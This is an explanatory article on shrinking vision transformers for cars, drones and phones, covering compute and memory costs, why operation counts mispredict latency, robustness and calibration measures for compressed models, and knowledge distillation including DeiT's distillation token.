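# Vision transformers for on-board hardware: how they are made small, and what shrinking them costs in safety

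## Why is a vision transformer hard to run on a car, drone or phone?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers in which every patch can draw on information from every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) took the transformer, until then used mainly for text, and applied it almost unchanged to images. The standard tool at the time was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image and so works mostly on local detail. The paper's largest model had 632 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. After training on some 300 million images, it correctly classified 88.55% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes.

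That accuracy takes a lot of arithmetic and memory. A data centre has plenty of both, but a battery-powered computer with no fan does not, so engineers shrink the network before they put it on board. The shrunken network may keep nearly all its accuracy on ordinary test photographs and still do worse in fog, on a rare object, or on an image deliberately altered to mislead it. Comparing a small model with the large one it replaces shows how much performance was lost, but judging whether the engineer chose well requires a comparison with another model that needs similar computing resources. A model may perform well below its large original and still be the best one that fits on the device.

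### One image through the network

DeiT-Small, the small ViT from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), is a good example. It has 12 layers and 22 million weights, and many of the experiments on shrinking ViTs start from it.

Given a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the network cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels square, which makes 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of 384 numbers. This step is the embedding, and the vector is the patch's token. The token doesn't record where the patch was in the picture, so the network adds a learned vector for that position to it. The network also puts one extra token into the sequence, the class token, which stands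 for no patch and starts out the same for every image. The sequence now has N = 197 tokens of width d = 384.

Each layer then does two things. The first is self-attention, in which three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. For a given token, the network takes the inner product of its query with the keys of all 197 tokens, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token receives the weighted average of all 197 values, so a patch with part of a wheel can pick up information from a patch with a bumper at the other end of the picture. DeiT-Small does this six times in parallel, in "heads" of width 64, and a fourth matrix combines the six results.

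The feed-forward network comes next and processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token from 384 numbers to 1,536, a non-linear function pushes most negative values close to zero, and a second matrix reduces the token back to 384 numbers. Self-attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the token instead of overwriting it.

After the twelfth layer, a final matrix converts the class token into 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is treated as its confidence. Networks that detect objects or label every pixel use the same stack of layers with a different final stage, which uses the patch tokens.

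### Counting the work

The usual unit of work is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition. Multiplying a token of width d by a d × d matrix takes d² of them. Queries, keys and values therefore cost 3Nd² for N tokens, and combining the heads costs another Nd². The feed-forward matrices are four times as large, so widening costs 4Nd² and narrowing costs 4Nd². Together that is 12Nd². In self-attention proper, each of N queries meets N keys at d multiply-adds a time, which gives N²d, and the weighted averages cost the same again. So one layer costs

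12Nd² + 2N²d

multiply-adds, the formula that *CMT* (2021) also gives for a standard block. For DeiT-Small it comes to 349 million plus 30 million. Twelve layers make 4.54 billion, and the embedding brings the total to about 4.6 billion. The weights follow from the same count: 12d² per layer is 1.77 million, twelve layers hold 21.2 million, and the embedding, the position vectors and the final matrix bring the total to 22 million. N does not enter into the weight count at all. A larger image needs no larger network, only more work from the same one.

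Self-attention proper accounts for N/(N + 6d) of a layer's computation. For DeiT-Small at 224 pixels, this is just under 8%. *ToaSt* (Moon, Park and Waslander, 2026) gives nearly the same figure, with about 61% for the feed-forward network. Attention's computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, but it only equals that of the rest of the layer at N = 6d. For DeiT-Small, that is 2,304 tokens, or an image about 768 pixels on a side. At 1,024 pixels, with patches of the same size, there are 4,097 tokens and attention takes 64% of the computation.

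| Step in one layer | Multiply-adds | Share at 224 pixels | Share at 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3Nd² | 23.0% | 9.0% |
| Comparing queries with keys | N²d | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| Averaging the values | N²d | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| Combining the heads | Nd² | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Feed-forward network | 8Nd² | 61.4% | 24.0% |

The whole network now needs about 243 billion multiply-adds, 53 times as many as before, for 21 times as many pixels. In wider models, attention overtakes the plain matrix multiplications at a higher token count. For ViT-Base, with d = 768, this happens at 4,608 tokens, which is why *DeVIT* (2026) reports that the plain matrix multiplications still dominate in that model at 384 pixels. *Swin Transformer* (2021) describes attention over the whole image as generally too computationally demanding, but is referring to far larger inputs.

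A vision transformer in a car has to process large images. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (Busemann, Töniges and Atzmueller, 2026) lists four standard driving datasets with image sizes from 0.9 to 2.5 megapixels. A frame from one of them, Cityscapes, measures 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. Cut into 16-pixel patches, it yields 8,193 tokens, including the class token, and DeiT-Small would need about 795 billion multiply-adds to process it. At 25 frames a second, that is 20 trillion multiply-adds, or 40 trillion single operations, every second. The workstation graphics card used in the paper's analysis peaks at 76.7 trillion operations a second. Running DeiT-Small on one camera would therefore take about half of the card's theoretical maximum, and real programs seldom get near that maximum.

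### What the computer on board lacks

The most obvious limit is memory. *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (Li, Paolieri and Golubchik, 2025) compares the 6 GB in an iPhone 15 with the 80 GB in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The weights of DeiT-Small fit easily on the phone, at 44 MB with 16 bits per number, but larger models and intermediate results can need much more. One object detector in the study, a transformer on top of a CNN, used 5.0 GB for a single image of 512 by 1,333 pixels. Models that read images and instructions and output robot movements can need even more. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, a survey by Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), puts one with 7 billion weights at roughly 14 GB. That approaches or exceeds the usable memory on a Jetson Orin NX, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and vehicles, because the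 operating system and sensor data share the same memory.

Bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from memory, matters as much as capacity. Busemann and colleagues give 448 GB per second for their desktop card, 204.8 for the Jetson AGX Orin and 68 for the cheaper Orin Nano. For an image 1,024 pixels on a side, the six heads of DeiT-Small produce about 100 million attention weights in every layer, or 200 MB at 16 bits. If the software writes these weights to memory and reads them back once, moving them takes an Orin Nano roughly 6 milliseconds per layer, or about 70 over the whole network. Fused programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing the weights, but much other memory traffic remains. In one of the two segmentation models that Busemann and colleagues profiled, such fusion could reduce the decoder's memory traffic by at most 29%.

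Li and colleagues tested for the same bottleneck on a Pixel 4 phone by changing its clock speeds. Raising the memory clock from its lowest to its highest setting made 75% of the ViTs more than 3.4 times as fast, but only 28% of the CNNs gained that much. Raising the processor clock helped the CNNs more than the ViTs. Together, these results mean that ViTs spend more of their time waiting for data than CNNs do.

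Power is also limited. Eliopoulos, Jajal and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning One More Token is Enough*, list maximum draws of 15 watts for an older Jetson TX2, 40 for the AGX Orin, and 300 for an A100 data-centre chip. Dedicated neural processors use even less, and those in *Quant-Trim in Practice* (2025) stayed under 10 watts. A drone powers its vision from the same battery that keeps it in the air.

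The power a chip draws turns into heat, which escapes slowly from a sealed case without a fan. When the chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) ran a language model repeatedly on an iPhone 16 Pro, and the model's speed settled 41.5% below its peak. On a Galaxy S24 Ultra, it dropped by 15%. A ViT loads the chip differently, so its slowdown will not match these percentages exactly. But the cooling is the same, so a speed measured in the first minute on a cold device overestimates what a camera that is always on can sustain.

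Finally, the model has to process each frame by a deadline. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), a study of spotting unexpected objects on the road, uses a safety target of 25 frames a second, or 40 milliseconds per frame. Its pipeline, built on a DINOv2-family ViT, took 13 milliseconds on an AGX Orin at its 640-pixel setting and 28 at 896, so a ViT can meet a driving deadline on a strong board with images of moderate size. On weaker boards, ViTs may miss that deadline. In *Are All Tokens Necessary for Visual Place Recognition?* (2026), a ViT that works out where a picture was taken needed 383 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Xavier NX, and a car at 100 km/h covers more than ten metres in that time. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) found large ViTs 8 to 12 times slower than a compact CNN-style network on an Orin Nano, and concluded that the board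 could run a large ViT once per detected bird but not on every frame.

A model can be fast enough on average and still miss deadlines, because other programs share its chip and memory and make its running time vary. Grover and colleagues count this variation, called jitter, among the main obstacles to reliable deployment. For example, a model that usually takes 30 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 when the computer is busiest will miss a 40-millisecond deadline at those times.

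### Why fewer operations can take longer

A model with fewer operations can be harder to run on a device than one with more. Many papers still rank models by operation count, which is easy to compute and does not depend on the device.

Busemann and colleagues timed three versions of Mask2Former, a transformer-based network that outlines each object in an image, on a Jetson Orin Nano with frames of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. The versions differed only in the decoder, the stage in which image tokens exchange information with candidate objects. The first used the standard decoder. The second used PEM, which cuts operations by having each candidate object draw information from only a selected token. The third used their own design, which pools every block of four tokens into one before the decoder and restores the fine detail afterwards with two convolutions.

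| Decoder | Operations (billions) | Time on Orin Nano | Memory traffic | Accuracy (AP, test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.3 | 98.5 ms | 4.90 GB | 21.9 |
| PEM | 13.2 | 111.0 ms | 3.62 GB | 19.5 |
| Pooled, then refined | 64.0 | 38.1 ms | 1.81 GB | 21.9 |

PEM does 32% less arithmetic and takes 13% longer. The pooled version does more than three times the arithmetic of the standard decoder and takes 61% less time, at the same accuracy. (The traffic figures come from the desktop card, at a slightly smaller image size, because the Jetson boards have no counter for them.)

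The reason is how much arithmetic each step does per byte of data. The desktop card can do 19.2 trillion operations a second on its ordinary cores and fetch 448 billion bytes, so a program has to do about 43 operations on each byte to keep those cores busy. In the standard Mask2Former decoder, the steps outside the large matrix multiplications did only 1.1 operations per byte and took up 70% of the time. These steps, such as normalising tokens, computing a softmax, or adding one vector to another, add little to the operation count, but each one reads all the tokens from memory and writes them back. Pooling reduces the amount of data moved, and the added convolutions do many operations on each byte they fetch.

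Memory traffic does not fully explain the differences in speed either. PEM moved 26% fewer bytes than the standard decoder and was still slower, perhaps because selecting tokens for each object breaks the work into small irregular steps. The title *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* therefore slightly oversimplifies the paper's results. The test also used a decoder behind a CNN rather than a plain ViT, although the same simple operations occur in every ViT layer.

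A network that does less arithmetic can still run more slowly. *Beyond MACs* (Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni, 2026) compares toy CNNs that use ordinary convolutions with ones that use depthwise convolutions, which are popular in mobile networks because they need so little arithmetic. On a Jetson TX2, a depthwise network with 42 million multiply-adds took 3.55 milliseconds, while an ordinary one with 463 million took 1.83. On a full-size graphics card the depthwise network was faster, so the ranking depends on the device.

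A graphics processor also works in batches, and a nearly empty batch takes as long as a full one. Eliopoulos and colleagues found that going from 97 tokens to 96 could cut the running time on an AGX Orin by up to 33%. Some chips include a fixed-function accelerator that can run only certain operations, so the graphics processor has to run the rest. In *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026), redesigning a ViT to avoid switching between the two raised its speed from 47.7 to 53.3 frames a second.

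Methods for shrinking a model can also make it slower. *Calibrate to the Clock, Not to FLOPs* (Trędowicz, Tabor and Struski, 2026) timed existing ways of discarding tokens from DeiT-Small on a GH200, a data-centre chip, with 32 images at a time. In 54 of 66 settings the modified model ran slower than the original, because choosing and rearranging the tokens took longer than the work it saved. On a weak chip, discarding tokens can save time. The place-recognition model on the Xavier NX took 285 milliseconds instead of 383 when it discarded half its tokens midway.

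Operation counts predict energy use no better than they predict running time. In *MicroViTv2* (2026), one design change raised the operation count but lowered the energy per image on an AGX Orin from 15.0 to 14.2 millijoules.

Nottebaum and colleagues found that operation counts track running time well among models of the same family. They are unreliable across families, where a buyer most needs them. Li and colleagues timed 190 ViTs on the processors of six phones from 2018 to 2021 and found them consistently slower than CNNs with similar operation counts. In one pair with about 5 billion operations each, the ViT took 1.75 times as long. A fair comparison therefore matches models on the time or energy they use on the device that will run them. If a ViT is more robust than a CNN with the same operation count, it may not be more robust than a CNN that runs equally fast or uses the same energy.

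### Why not send the image to a data centre?

Phones send images to a server for many tasks, but for a moving machine the connection is the weak point. An uncompressed Cityscapes frame is 6.3 MB, so one camera at 25 frames a second produces about 1.3 gigabits per second, and a car has several cameras. Compression reduces the volume but takes time and removes detail. If the answer takes 100 milliseconds to come back, a car at 100 km/h has moved nearly three metres, and in a tunnel the answer may not come back at all. A satellite in low orbit is out of sight of any one ground station for most of each orbit. Sending images of streets and homes also raises privacy questions. Li and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the device runs the early layers and a server runs the rest, which keeps the image on the device but still depends on the connection.

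For this reason, the current systems that Grover and colleagues describe split the work between a large model on a server, which does the slow reasoning, and a compressed model on the device, which handles the perception and control that cannot wait. Some systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, run entirely on the robot, and they too rely on a compressed model to react in time.

### What there is to shrink

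A ViT with L layers costs about L(12Nd² + 2N²d) multiply-adds, and most methods lower one of the quantities in that expression.

- Knowledge distillation gets by with fewer weights, by training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a large "teacher".
- Cheaper token mixing reduces the cost of exchanging information between tokens, for instance by confining attention to small windows or replacing it with convolution or pooling.
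- Token reduction lowers N, by dropping or merging tokens on the way through the network.
- Early exit lowers L for easy images, by answering from an intermediate layer once the model seems confident enough.
- Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers from a network that has already been trained.
- Quantization leaves the formula alone and uses fewer bits per number, so that the 22 million weights of DeiT-Small take 11 MB at 4 bits instead of 88 MB at 32.

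The formula gives a rough estimate of how much each approach can save. At 224 pixels, replacing the attention products with something that required no computation would cut DeiT-Small's operations by only 8%, while halving the number of tokens from the start would cut them by 52%. At 1,024 pixels, the same replacement would cut operations by 64%. Fewer operations may not make the model faster, however. Saha and Xu (2025), in *Vision Transformers on the Edge*, note that removing scattered individual weights often brings no speedup, because the chip still fetches and multiplies in regular blocks. Removing whole heads or layers suits the hardware, but often reduces accuracy more.

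## How can one tell whether a smaller model is less safe?

Papers on compressed models nearly always report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's most probable class is the right one. On ImageNet, the test images are usually the 50,000 in the validation set, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 79.5% after compression, this shows only that the small model is almost as good as the large one on average, for images like those in the test set.

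### What an average can hide

Recall is the share of one class's images that the model gets right. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images. If recall for one class falls from 80% to 40%, the model misses 20 more images out of 50,000, and its overall accuracy falls by 0.04 points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.18 points on that many images. A tiny improvement on the other 999 classes would cancel it. On a road, the rare class might be people in wheelchairs. Sara Hooker and colleagues audited pruned networks for this kind of loss.

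Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including how evenly accuracy and confidence were spread across classes. More accurate models were usually more even. But this pattern comes from comparing different networks, and a single network could keep its average accuracy through compression while becoming less even.

Recall is also hard to measure, because most test sets have few images of any one class. With 50 images and a true recall of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, so the measured recall could easily fall anywhere between about 69% and 91%.

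Testing both models on the same images makes it much easier to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the original recognises 40 images out of 50 and the small model 32. If they were tested on different images, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 16-point gap could well be luck. Now suppose they were tested on the same 50, and the small model failed on eight that the original got right, with no cases the other way round. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all eight would favour the same model only once in 128 tries. When 1,000 classes are searched for the worst one, some will still look bad by chance, so a suspicious class needs a second test on fresh images.

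Using the same images also lets an engineer measure changed predictions, the share of images on which the compressed model answers differently from the original. Two models that are each right on 80% of the images can disagree on anywhere from none to 40% of them. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, so it works on a month of footage from the actual camera. But it doesn't show which model was right, and a switch between two wrong answers counts as much as a pedestrian that only the original detected. Two copies of one network trained from different random starts also disagree on some images, so the natural baseline is how often the original disagrees with a retrained copy of itself.

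*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines a similar-sounding measure, flip probability, which is how often a single model's answer changes between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing image. ResNet-18, a small CNN, changed its answer 15.6% of the time when only the scale of the picture changed.

### Corrupted images

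The same paper introduced ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark. It applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, among them sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error adds up the model's error rates E over the severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

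CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of brightened ones. The mean of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. A variant, relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing, so it measures how much a model deteriorates when images are corrupted.

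| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet (compact) | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| CondenseNet, heavily pruned | 28.9% | 84.6 | – |
| CondenseNet (compact) | 26.3% | 80.8 | – |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean images and damaged ones. For a machine that has to work in snow, the total number of mistakes matters more. The drop in accuracy shows how far a test on clean images overrates the model. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar measure, the gap between training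 accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. The model with the smallest gap can be less accurate on both the training images and the corrupted ones.

SqueezeNet is more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but has a higher mean corruption error (mCE), so clean accuracy alone can miss a loss of robustness. The mCE is an average across types of corruption and can hide large differences between them. SqueezeNet makes 3% fewer errors than AlexNet in fog but 34% more on JPEG-compressed images, which would matter on a device that compresses its pictures before analysing them.

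Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the CondenseNets, which have sparse convolutions and pruned weights, are slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. The result depends on which larger model is used for comparison. The less compressed CondenseNet is clearly less robust than DenseNet-121 but slightly more robust than VGG-19, a much larger network with nearly the same error on clean images.

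### Photographs nobody has altered

Software can easily add fog to images in graded amounts, but real images differ from the training set in ways that nobody has written a formula for. Several test sets therefore collect unaltered pictures. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for robustness tests, includes all of the following test sets.

| Test set | ImageNet classes covered | What differs from ImageNet |
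|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | Cartoons, graphics, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Sketches, with no detailed texture or colour |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Objects against odd backgrounds, rotated or seen from unusual angles |

ImageNet-V2 looks like the least demanding test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it by following the original ImageNet collection process as closely as they could, but every model they tested lost roughly 10 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures are not simply impossible to classify.

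ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation, because the dataset contains only pictures that one particular network misclassified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found a sharp bend in the results at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models below it scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A compressed model that loses one point on ordinary images may therefore lose eight on ImageNet-A without anything unusual having happened to it, and two weak models may both score near zero even if they are very different.

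These tests are still needed when a model does well on ImageNet-C. Among models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2, after adjusting both for ordinary accuracy.

### Unknown objects and misplaced confidence

All the tests so far assume that each image belongs to one of the classes the model was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging images that belong to none of them. (Many papers also use "OOD" for shifted images of known classes, which is a different problem.) The usual method gives each image a strangeness score, such as one minus the model's highest class probability, and flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

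The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unknown image scores higher than a random known one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unknown objects are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. A detector with an AUROC well above 90% can catch 90% of unknown objects while raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary frames. If one frame in 1,000 contains an unknown object, 100,000 frames produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

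The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does reflect false alarms, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct. But its value depends on the mix of images in the test, and random guessing gets an AUPR equal to the share of images from unknown classes. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports AUPR on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from classes outside the usual 1,000. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) reports AUROC on the same set, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Hesse and colleagues left OOD detection out of their nine qualities because the result depends on the detection method as well as on the network.

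Confidence matters for known objects too. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the images into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of images in each bin. In *An Impartial Take*, the CNN BiT-R50x1 had an ECE of 1.6% on ordinary ImageNet images, 10.0% on ImageNet-R and 19.7% on ImageNet-A. Good calibration on familiar images is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

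A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful, either. A model that gives every image 80% confidence and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. This matters for early exit, which relies on confidence to pick out the easy images.

Negative log-likelihood, a stricter measure, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. A correct answer at 90% adds 0.11, while a mistake that gave the correct class only 1% adds 4.6, so confident errors weigh heavily. Accuracy and calibration both affect the result, so one can't tell from the number alone which of them changed.

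### Worse than expected, or just worse?

A small model is usually less accurate on ordinary images than the large model it came from, and one would expect it to do worse in fog too. A careful test on ordinary images is a good guide to the loss in fog unless the small model does even worse there than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, in which case the test underestimates the loss.

Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness. They fit a curve β to many standard models, which gives the accuracy under shift that is typical for each level of ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is then

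ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

Recht and colleagues give a line for predicting a model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from its accuracy on ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. A large model with 82% on ImageNet should get 70.8% on the new images, and a small one with 76% should get 64.2%. If the small model does get 64.2%, it scores 6.6 points below the large one, but its effective robustness, the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy, is zero. If it gets 61%, its effective robustness is −3.2 points, a loss that its ImageNet accuracy did not predict.

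The line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data is often a good guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 across 219 models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they varied model size along with other settings, and the models stayed on the line. This is evidence that small models lose no more accuracy on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy predicts. However, those networks were trained at their final size, and quantizing or pruning a finished network might have a different effect.

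Tests on corrupted images give more support to the idea of a penalty for smaller models. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced DenseNet-121 with the larger DenseNet-161, relative mCE fell from 92.8 to 84.6. The larger network was more accurate to begin with and also lost less accuracy when images were corrupted. Miller and colleagues found that under some shifts, ordinary accuracy does not usefully predict accuracy after the shift. On slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

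Even a strong correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can come from averaging over very different images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Because a search like this is bound to find something, they also checked the result on models that had played no part in the search, and found that random subsets kept the positive correlation. In another of their datasets, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to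 reverse the relationship.

The baseline is also a problem when the models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual definition of effective robustness relies on a single ordinary test set. If a large teacher was trained on web photographs and its student only on ImageNet, the ImageNet test set resembles the student's training data more closely than the teacher's.

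### Which rival?

Effective robustness compares a model with a trend, but an engineer has to choose between particular models. If the large original is too slow for the device, the alternatives are other models that need equal computing resources. Ho and colleagues come close to making this comparison. They took 3,000 ViTs of different shapes from three large trained networks, divided one group of 1,000 into 30 bands by number of weights, and picked the model with the best ordinary accuracy in each band. Under shift, these models were generally not the best of their size. Across the whole collection, models whose ordinary accuracies were within about 1.4 points of each other differed by 3.8 points on average under shift, and by up to 11.85. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because a trend line that runs from weak models to strong ones can predict large differences well without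 helping an engineer choose between two models one point apart, as engineers often must.

Hesse and colleagues matched CNNs and transformers to within a million weights. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy, but on corrupted images the transformers kept 69% of their accuracy and the CNNs 62%. Phones tend to run ViTs more slowly than CNNs with similar operation counts, so matching the models on running time instead might allow larger CNNs and narrow the gap.

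### From test images to accidents

None of these numbers is an accident rate. Hesse and colleagues call their own tests "merely proxies", and Taori and colleagues write that validating safety takes careful analysis in the application domain. ImageNet accuracy gives every error the same weight, so mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post would count no more than confusing two breeds of dog. In driving, errors have very different consequences, as when a car brakes for a plastic bag or fails to brake for a child.

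Safety depends as much on the rest of the machine as on the model. A car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many frames, and the car may also have radar. If a model misses 20% of pedestrians in single frames, and the misses are independent, it will miss the same pedestrian five times in a row about 0.03% of the time. If fog causes the misses, they are not independent, and the figure could be as high as 20%. Two models with identical recall could therefore lead to very different rates of failing to brake. Speed also matters, because a less accurate model that produces its output within 40 milliseconds may prevent a collision that a more accurate one would detect too late. A test before release therefore has to cover the camera, the deadline and the braking logic as well as the network.

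## How does a small model learn from a large one, and does it inherit the large one's robustness?

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher network. Training takes more computation because the teacher must also process the images, but the device runs only the student. Waymo and other developers of self-driving cars use distillation for their on-board models. A network with early exits can also act as the teacher of its own earlier layers.

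A student usually does better than an equally small network trained without a teacher. How close it comes to the teacher depends heavily on the images. In one current family of models, the smallest student scores 3 points below its teacher on ordinary photographs and 31 points below on drawings and other renditions.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

When an ordinary classifier is trained on a photograph labeled "truck", training raises the probability of that class and lowers all the others. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed also training the small model (the student) to match the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) assigns to each class. A good teacher gives a picture of a truck some probability of being a bus and almost none of being a pedestrian, so the student also learns which classes look alike.

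Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = c₁ KL(y, q) + c₂ KL(p, q).

The label y assigns probability 1 to the correct class, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the two targets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different.

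A confident teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, which leaves little to learn from the rest. The usual remedy is to divide all scores, the teacher's and the student's, by a temperature τ before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

Suppose the teacher's scores for a picture of a truck are 6 for truck, 4 for bus and 0 for pedestrian. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. With τ = 4, they are 54.7%, 33.2% and 12.2%, so the difference between bus and pedestrian carries more weight. A half-trained student with scores of 3, 1 and 1 already answers correctly, with 78.7% for truck, but it gives bus and pedestrian 10.7% each. The table shows how hard each target pushes the student's three scores up or down in the next training step.

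| Target | Truck | Bus | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Teacher, τ = 1 | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Teacher, τ = 4 | +0.38 | +0.23 | −0.61 |

The label pushes bus and pedestrian down equally. The teacher's probabilities push only the pedestrian down, and at the higher temperature they clearly raise the bus. The last row includes a factor of τ² = 16. Without it, the higher temperature would shrink the teacher's pushes to between 0.01 and 0.04, and the label's pushes would far outweigh them.

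Distillation in this basic form doesn't always help. Týbl and Neumann tried it on 14 teacher-student pairs of CNNs with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using the same settings for each pair. Ten students did better than when trained alone, by up to 3.7 points, and four did slightly worse. With improved versions of the loss, all 14 gained. Their own version gives less weight to teacher outputs that look unreliable, to keep the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

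### DeiT's distillation token

Touvron and colleagues brought distillation to vision transformers in 2020 with DeiT. They kept only the teacher's top answer and used it as a second label, next to the true one. This answer still adds information, although keeping it alone seems to discard what the teacher's full output shows about similar classes. Training programs crop pictures at random, and a crop from a photograph of a cat may show only the sofa. The true label stays "cat", while the teacher's answer depends on what is in the crop.

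The student gets an extra token for this purpose, the distillation token. It passes through all the layers alongside the class token. After the last layer, the class token has to predict the true label and the distillation token has to predict the teacher's answer:

L = ½ CE(true label, class token) + ½ CE(teacher's answer, distillation token),

where CE, the cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability that the token's output gives to that class. In use, the network combines the two predictions. The sequence grows from 197 tokens to 198, so the computation rises by only about half a percent.

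Learning from a CNN teacher raised DeiT-Small's ImageNet accuracy from 79.8% to 81.2%, and the larger DeiT-Base's from 81.8% to 83.4%. Training the student to match soft probabilities instead had brought no gain. CNN teachers also worked better than transformer teachers, perhaps because the student picked up some of the CNN's preference for local detail, which a ViT otherwise has to learn from many examples.

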